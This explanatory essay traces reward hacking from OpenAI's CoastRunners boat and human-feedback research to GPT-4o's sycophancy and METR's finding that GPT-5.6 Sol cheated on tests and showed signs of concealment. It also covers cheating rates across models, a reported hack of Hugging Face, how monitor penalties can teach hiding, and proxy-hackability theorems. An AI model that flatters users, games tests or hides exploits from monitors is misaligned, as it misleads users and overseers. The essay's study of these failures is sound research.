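On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

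The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from the buttons gives the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 1. If the buttons count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.52. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6.

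OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. Training may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have contributed. OpenAI also changed those instructions as its first response to the problem.

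The judgments came from many real users, but users rated an answer right after reading it, long before they learned whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A second set of human judgments failed to reveal the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on automatic tests, but none measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had spent considerable time with the model, which is the kind of slow, careful evaluation that Amodei and colleagues had treated as the standard in 2016. OpenAI said afterward that it would give such testing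 more weight and let it block a launch.

### Unit tests as rewards

Written rewards have returned in training for mathematics and programming, where a problem may have a known answer and a program can be tested. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits it with many of AI's gains in reasoning. The usual check in coding is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the new code on selected inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), unit tests are appealing because software can produce them automatically and run them in huge numbers, which would be impossible with human judges.

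But unit tests are still a proxy. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests check it on three lists. A function that returns three stored answers without sorting anything earns the full reward. This is a misspecified reward, since the tests worked as written but covered too few cases.

A coding model can also tamper with the tests or look up a finished solution on the internet. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes such active exploitation from ordinary gaps in the tests. In both cases, a program passes when it should not, and training makes similar behavior more likely. Tests can also fail a correct program, for instance by requiring a detail the task didn't specify, and training then discourages good work.

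A thorough set of tests is a much better proxy than the boat's score, which helps explain why the approach has worked so well. However, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In the tests it describes, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found none of the evaluations useful.

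### Eleven hours or more than 270

Exploits also make it difficult to measure how capable a model is. METR's measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the model's running time, so the model may finish those tasks much faster.

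In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

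| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest figure corresponds to nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimates differ this much because the longest tasks largely determine where the model's success rate drops to one half. If a model cheats on several of these tasks, whether METR sees a drop at all depends on how it scores those attempts. Excluding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves some informative long tasks with no data.

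METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The evaluation shows that GPT-5.6 Sol exploits written tests, but it can't establish that the model learned to do this from rewards based on such tests. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

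### Who cheats, and how often

Rates of cheating differ widely between models. IT Brew reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The next lowest rate was 39 percent, and xAI's Grok cheated 78 percent of the time. In December 2026, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* covered a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, in which rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

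Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent in that comparison, less than half its rate on CheatBench, so the figures depend on the test. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is also based on only 25 scenarios. But the large differences between companies suggest that training on written checks doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Cheating can also affect more than test scores. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face as a prime example.

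### Penalize the cheat or repair the test?

Subtracting reward whenever a monitor detects cheating can backfire by rewarding the model for hiding it. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly one time in ten and gets 1 point for a pass, so honest work earns 0.1 points on average. Cheating always passes, but the model loses 1 point instead of gaining 1 if the monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor catches 40 percent of cases, cheating earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, twice as much as honest work. If the model learns to hide its cheating well enough that the monitor catches only 10 percent of cases, cheating earns 0.8 points.

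Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their actions in this way. METR found signs of concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tried repairing the tests instead. Their system lets a model keep the reward when it exploits a flaw, so training doesn't encourage it to hide the exploit. The system also patches the flawed environment so that the same exploit stops working later in training. The NERO developers used the same remedy when their robots walked up walls, but Tencent's system applies it throughout training.

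In 20 controlled experiments, the repairs reduced the cumulative rate of reward hacking from 36.9 percent to 0.06 percent. The models also improved at the real task, and the share of problems outside the training set that they solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7 to 46.7 percent. Repairing the environments only before training worked less well, because some flaws emerged only once the policy was good enough to find them. The method still can't patch an exploit until it has been detected, so a flaw that nobody notices keeps rewarding the model for the wrong behavior.

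## From exploits to human judgments: the argument step by step

Tencent's engineers kept their written tests and repaired them as models found the flaws. OpenAI had proposed a bigger change in June 2017, when it described removing "the need for humans to write goal functions" as a step towards safe AI. It never set out its reasons as a formal argument, but its posts, papers and interviews from 2016 and 2017 rest on four premises:

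- Agents maximize the reward as written, even when this defeats its purpose.
- Designers cannot foresee every gap between the written reward and its purpose.
- People can recognize good behavior more easily than they can specify it.
- A reward model fitted to people's continuing judgments follows their intent better than a written reward does.

Exploits of written rewards, such as the boat circling in a lagoon, are evidence only for the premises about agents and designers. Someone could accept both premises and conclude that laboratories should test their rewards for longer. To conclude that rewards should be learned from human judgments, OpenAI also needs the premises about recognition and continuing judgments.

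### Agents that maximize the written reward

The boat is the best example of an agent defeating the purpose of its reward, because circling earned more than any normal race could. The looping characters in Gym Retro and the hiders who fled with a box are similar examples. Box surfing and Sonic's slip through the wall are weaker support, since those agents did pursue the designers' goal and the fault was in the simulated physics. OpenAI Five and Dactyl maximized written rewards and mostly did what their designers wanted. The premise therefore holds only conditionally. An agent pursues whatever its reward function rewards, and whether that defeats the purpose depends on the function and the environment.

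Agents don't reliably find the maximum, either. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies, so a better algorithm can suddenly produce a different kind of behavior. One of their examples is Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner that Christiano and colleagues taught to move on one leg. In 2021 other researchers got it to turn cartwheels, and the new behavior beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

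### Gaps that designers miss

In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that designers miss gaps partly because a small change in a reward can lead to a big change in behavior, so a designer can look at a reward, think its meaning is clear, and be wrong.

The other reason is that complex goals are hard to write as a program. A short script can check who won a game of chess or Go, but checking whether a conversation is good involves far more. A programmer who tries to write down the whole goal will need a very long time and will probably make an error, and a shorter program will leave out too much.

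This is a strong argument about conversation, but the boat doesn't illustrate it, because crossing a finish line is about as simple a goal as checkmate. Amodei told Wiblin that nobody could change how CoastRunners awards points, so the gap between the score and the goal came from using the game's existing score. ROUGE is a much better example, because counting shared words misses most of what makes a summary good.

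Designers also foresee some gaps between the reward and the intended goal. The Dota 2 team subtracted the enemy's rewards so that the two teams could not both gain by farming peacefully, and the Sonic researchers rewarded position so that moving in a loop would earn no net reward. Other gaps are easy to close once someone has seen the exploit. For example, a penalty kept the hiders in the arena. Lehman and colleagues also collected stories of harder cases, in which each patch led to another exploit.

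Human feedback doesn't remove this problem. The people who wrote the instructions for judging summaries did not foresee that labelers would reward copying.

### Recognizing good behavior

OpenAI's announcement calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The same post ends with a six-line formula for the backflip, which weakens the claim that it is hard to specify. Summaries are a better example, because people could judge them and ROUGE scores stopped matching those judgments as the summaries improved.

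The premise also requires people to judge correctly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that they may not, warning that the algorithm can do no better than the evaluator's intuition about which behavior looks right. The gripper is the clearest case against the premise, because the evaluators mistook its behavior for a grasp. There is a similar case with language models, where users gave a thumbs-up to flattery.

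Amodei's example for Wiblin shows how the two difficulties can occur together. A personal assistant should make its user's life easier but not pass the user's private information to their boss. A programmer would struggle to write down every rule of this kind. A person comparing two replies could easily pick the more useful one, but would not notice a leak in a message the replies don't show.

### Judgments that continue during training

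The endless volleys in Pong and the frozen reward models in Atari games are good evidence that people have to keep judging as the policy changes. But both comparisons were between learned rewards, and fewer experiments compared a learned reward with a written one.

The largest set of tasks was the fifteen standard ones from 2017, where results were good for the robots and mixed for Atari. But Christiano and colleagues measured success by the written rewards they had hidden from the agents, so their main evidence that learned rewards work depends on those written rewards measuring the tasks well. The later test against ROUGE does not have this weakness, because people judged the summaries.

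Continuing judgments can also reinforce a mistake, as the gripper and probably ChatGPT's user ratings show.

People can also keep correcting a written reward. A fair test would give one group an hour to compare clips and another an hour to watch the agent and edit its reward function. OpenAI's backflip experiment comes closest to such a test, but the researchers spent twice as long on the reward function and judged both flips themselves.

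### Who cited the boat

The boat plays a smaller part in OpenAI's published case for human judgments than later accounts suggest. When Christiano and colleagues mention concerns about misaligned objectives, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, along with works by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but not the boat post. The boat post refers readers to the same agenda for a longer discussion. Amodei co-wrote the agenda, the boat post and the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

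He also signed the June 2017 announcement with Christiano and Alex Ray. It opens with the danger of using a simple proxy for a complex goal but doesn't mention the boat, which would have been an obvious example. The only exploit it describes is the gripper, which counts against the new method.

In August 2017 OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the method, with a post called *Gathering human feedback*. It includes a program that learns to predict human approval, an example agent and a web page where people give feedback. Excluding the agents, it is less than 1,000 lines of code. The post contrasts occasional human feedback with "hand-crafted reward functions". According to the post, OpenAI developed the technique as a step towards safe AI, and it also suits tasks whose rewards are hard to specify. The post doesn't mention any exploits, though they would support its point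 about safety.

Clark, who had written the boat post with Amodei, also left the boat out when he explained the method in his newsletter. In *Amazon now has over 100,000 Kiva robots*, he describes human feedback as a replacement for a hand-tuned goal and says it lets agents learn things that are "hard to specify via traditional objectives".

Amodei did connect the two in conversation. In his interview with Wiblin, he used the boat as his example of reward hacking and later described the preference paper as work on both reward hacking and the shortage of human time for supervision. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that month, he also starts with the problem of goals.

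Journalists linked exploits more closely to learning from human feedback. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) presented the method as protection against badly chosen hard-coded goals. According to Engadget (2017), the main problem behind the research was an AI that finds the most efficient way to the maximum reward. Inverse retold the boat story, crediting Wired, and opened its next paragraph, on the decision to try human feedback, with "So, DeepMind and OpenAI decided".

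Some details changed when research papers retold these examples. Skalse and colleagues have the boat collecting "powerups", whereas the 2016 post mentions only targets. "Powerups" may still be accurate, since Amodei told Wiblin that the targets also make the boat go faster. Skalse and colleagues also write that the gripper tricked the reward model, while OpenAI wrote that it tricked the evaluators. This second difference matters more because additional human answers can correct a reward model's errors about people's judgments, but not the evaluators' own misreading of the picture.

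### Did the boat prompt the method?

The idea of learning from human judgments predates OpenAI's December 2016 post about the boat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed learning to predict a human evaluation six months earlier, in June, and the boat post lists human feedback among the directions that OpenAI "is exploring". The "So" in Inverse's article implies a different order, in which OpenAI saw the boat go wrong and then turned to human judgments.

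OpenAI's announcements do not date the first preference experiments, so it is unclear whether anyone was already comparing clips when the boat exploit occurred. The exploit may have encouraged the project or helped explain it to colleagues. Amodei recalled that some people at OpenAI doubted that useful safety work was possible so early, and that he wanted to show them concrete examples.

A common origin explains the record better than the idea that the boat led to the method. Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, and a year later its safety team was still just him and Christiano, with a third person about to start. Both had helped write the 2016 agenda, and they went on to work through it. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) also separates the two subjects, covering the boat in its first part, among examples of machine learning gone wrong, and learning from preferences in its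 last.

### Krakovna's list and the missing successes

People who argue for learning rewards from human judgments today can cite many more exploits than the boat. Victoria Krakovna's list, the source of the roughly 60 examples mentioned earlier, has become the standard reference for exploits, and Skalse and colleagues cite it as evidence that such behavior is common.

The list shows that exploits happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the written rewards that caused no trouble. The same 60 examples could have come from 600 projects that each used a written reward, a failure rate of one in ten, or from 60,000 such projects, a rate of one in a thousand.

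People are also more likely to report an exploit if it is funny or makes a good video, and they rarely write about a robot arm that stacks its bricks as intended. This selection makes written rewards look worse than they are. Undetected exploits have the opposite effect, and box surfing shows how easily a team could miss one.

In the boat post, Clark and Amodei explain why designers use proxies, then briefly acknowledge the missing successes by writing that proxies often work well. Skalse and colleagues are pessimistic about proxies in theory, but they also write that researchers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

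Unlike a list of exploits, an experiment can show how many rewards were tested in total. Skalse and colleagues report that five of the nine deliberately flawed proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* led to reward hacking. That is a high rate, but the rate is probably lower for rewards that designers have tried to get right.

Learned rewards have the same gap in their record, because there is no count of the projects in which human judges noticed nothing wrong. Comparing how many famous exploits each method has had would therefore be a poor way to choose between them.

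The list includes plenty of designers who were surprised when their rewards failed. Even a few such cases are enough to show that designers can't always tell in advance which rewards will fail. Showing that most written rewards fail would require a failure rate, which can't be calculated because the total number of written rewards is missing.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues tried to replace the anecdotes with a general result, the theorem mentioned at the start. Their paper also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and *unhackable* otherwise.

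A hypothetical robot shows that a small error in the proxy reward can make the pair of true and proxy rewards hackable. The robot cleans the attic with probability p and the kitchen with probability q. The owner values both rooms equally, so the true return is p + q. The designer has slightly undervalued the kitchen, so the proxy return is p + 0.9q.

| Policy | Attic (p) | Kitchen (q) | Proxy return | True return |
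|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| After | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The robot now does less work in the kitchen and more in the attic, but the increase in the attic is slightly smaller than the decrease in the kitchen. This change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Such a change exists unless the two functions assign the rooms values in the same proportions or one function is constant. The paper's abstract mentions only constant functions, but the theorem includes both exceptions.

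The proof for larger problems uses the same idea. The expected return of a policy is

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy does so. The formula is linear in F, as the robot's return is linear in p and q. If the agent can adjust its behavior a little in every direction, it can find an adjustment that raises one sum and lowers the other.

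The result depends on these small adjustments. Suppose the robot must either always clean or never clean each room. It then has only four policies, with proxy returns of 0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9 and true returns of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The two returns never put a pair of policies in opposite orders, so the same proxy is now unhackable. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding sets in which all the policies' visit counts lie on one straight line.

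Simplifying a goal can go wrong even when the set of possible policies is finite. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot that cannot randomize which rooms it cleans has three equally important rooms to clean. The designer can safely leave one room out of the reward. If the designer leaves out two, the robot will prefer cleaning the one rewarded room to cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two is better.

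Skalse and colleagues found that the theorem still holds when they consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, so the result does not depend on an algorithm visiting bad policies.

### The theorem and learned rewards

The proof does not depend on where the proxy came from. The 0.9 in the example could be a designer's guess or the output of a neural network that learned the kitchen's value from 900 comparisons. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

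The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either human judgments or written rewards. It also doesn't show how much damage a hackable proxy does. If new answers improved the robot's estimate from 0.9 to 0.99, the proxy would still be hackable. But for the same amount of kitchen work given up, the most true return the robot could lose without lowering its proxy return would fall to a tenth of what it was. The case for continuing to collect human judgments depends on this kind of improvement, which the definition of hackability doesn't measure.

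Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a 1 percent loss like a catastrophe. It also counts behavior with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to discover. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

Later papers agree that the requirement for an unhackable proxy is strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and argues for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the goal and specifies how low the true reward must be before a case counts as hacking. Its analysis covers both learned and hand-written proxies.

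Even with a correct reward, an agent can exploit a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to two versions of an environment, such as a simulator and reality, that share a reward. An agent can exploit the simulator if one policy scores higher than another there but lower in reality. For large sets of policies, such exploitation is again nearly always possible. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a useful safe model exists.

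This result is relevant to box surfing. The paper also shows how to rewrite any exploit of a faulty model as a case of reward hacking, using the same two policies and a second reward function. This gives some mathematical support to Krakovna and colleagues, who count simulator bugs as a kind of misspecification.

### Inverse reward design

Designers can still use written rewards, despite their gaps, by having the agent treat them as clues to the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name *inverse reward design*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes their approach as treating the reward function as an observation, possibly imperfect, of what the designer meant.

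The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behavior in the environments the designer had in mind. In simplified form, the probability that a designer with a certain true goal would write a certain reward is proportional to

exp(β × G)

Here G is the true return that an agent trained on the written reward gets in those environments, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which goals could explain the written reward.

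In the invented boat race, suppose the designer tested the score only on courses where targets don't reappear. There, an agent that maximizes the score also finishes the race. A designer who wanted points and a designer who wanted a finished race could both have written that reward, so the agent gives each goal a probability of one half. It then meets a course with a lagoon. Circling is worth 30 if the goal is points and 0 if the goal is to finish, while a complete race is worth 20 under either goal. The averages are

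0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 for circling

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 for racing

The agent races even though no human has judged a clip. It would circle only if it put the odds that points were the goal above two to one. A cautious agent, which judges each action by its worst case, would race even then.

The real boat would have been a harder case for inverse reward design. OpenAI's researchers used a score that a game company had written for human players, and they trained the agent on the course that contained the lagoon. An agent that assumed the researchers had checked the score on this course would have inferred that they probably wanted it to circle. The method also needs a set of possible goals that includes the right one, so someone has to think of finishing the race as a candidate.

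Russell made uncertainty about the goal a general principle. Quanta Magazine (2020) lists his three rules for machines: their only objective is to realize human preferences, they start out uncertain what those preferences are, and they learn about them from human behavior. The method of Christiano and colleagues also learns from people, but it uses its uncertainty, measured by disagreement among three reward models, only to choose the next question. An agent following Russell's rules might also avoid behavior on which the models disagree.

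### Repairing rewards and limiting optimization

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines written rewards with human judgments by using feedback to correct a reward function instead of replacing it. Like *Correlated Proxies*, the paper describes the definition by Skalse and colleagues as particularly strict, but it meets that definition by considering only two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired and true rewards are not hackable for this pair, so if the repaired reward favors the first policy over the reference, the first policy is at least as good as the reference by the true reward.

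Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization. They also mention imitation and "quantilizers", which choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one. OpenAI limited optimization for GPT-2 by penalizing it for drifting from the original model. The hide-and-seek researchers wanted better ways to build environments without flaws. All of these responses are based on the premise that agents exploit gaps and that designers miss some, but none requires people to judge the agent's behavior throughout training.

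### The boat in 2025

Clark discussed the boat again in October 2025, in a talk at a conference in Berkeley. By then he and Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls Amodei's reaction when he found the behavior: "I love this boat", because "It explains the safety problem".

His account has changed since 2016. He now places the boat in the center of the course instead of an isolated lagoon, and describes a single high-score barrel instead of three targets. He also says the boat bounces off walls and sets itself on fire "so it could run over the high score barrel again", whereas in the original post the fires are only a side effect.

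He then asks whether the boat differs at all from a language model that tries to optimize a confusing reward function that correlates with being helpful in a conversation. He answers that it doesn't, with the words "You're absolutely right", which he had used earlier in the talk to mock flattering chatbots.

In 2016, Clark and Amodei thought a little human feedback might have kept the boat on course. Clark doesn't say where the confusing reward for helpfulness comes from, but by the time he made the comparison, laboratories had been training language models on human judgments for years, because no program can simply measure helpfulness. His comparison thus applies the lesson of the boat to the kind of reward that was supposed to prevent such behavior.

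The comparison is a fair warning about proxies, and the theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports it. But it leaves out a practical difference. Anyone watching the boat could see that it never finished, and a program can reward progress around a track. Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to spot, and there is no equivalent measure of good advice that a program could check instead.
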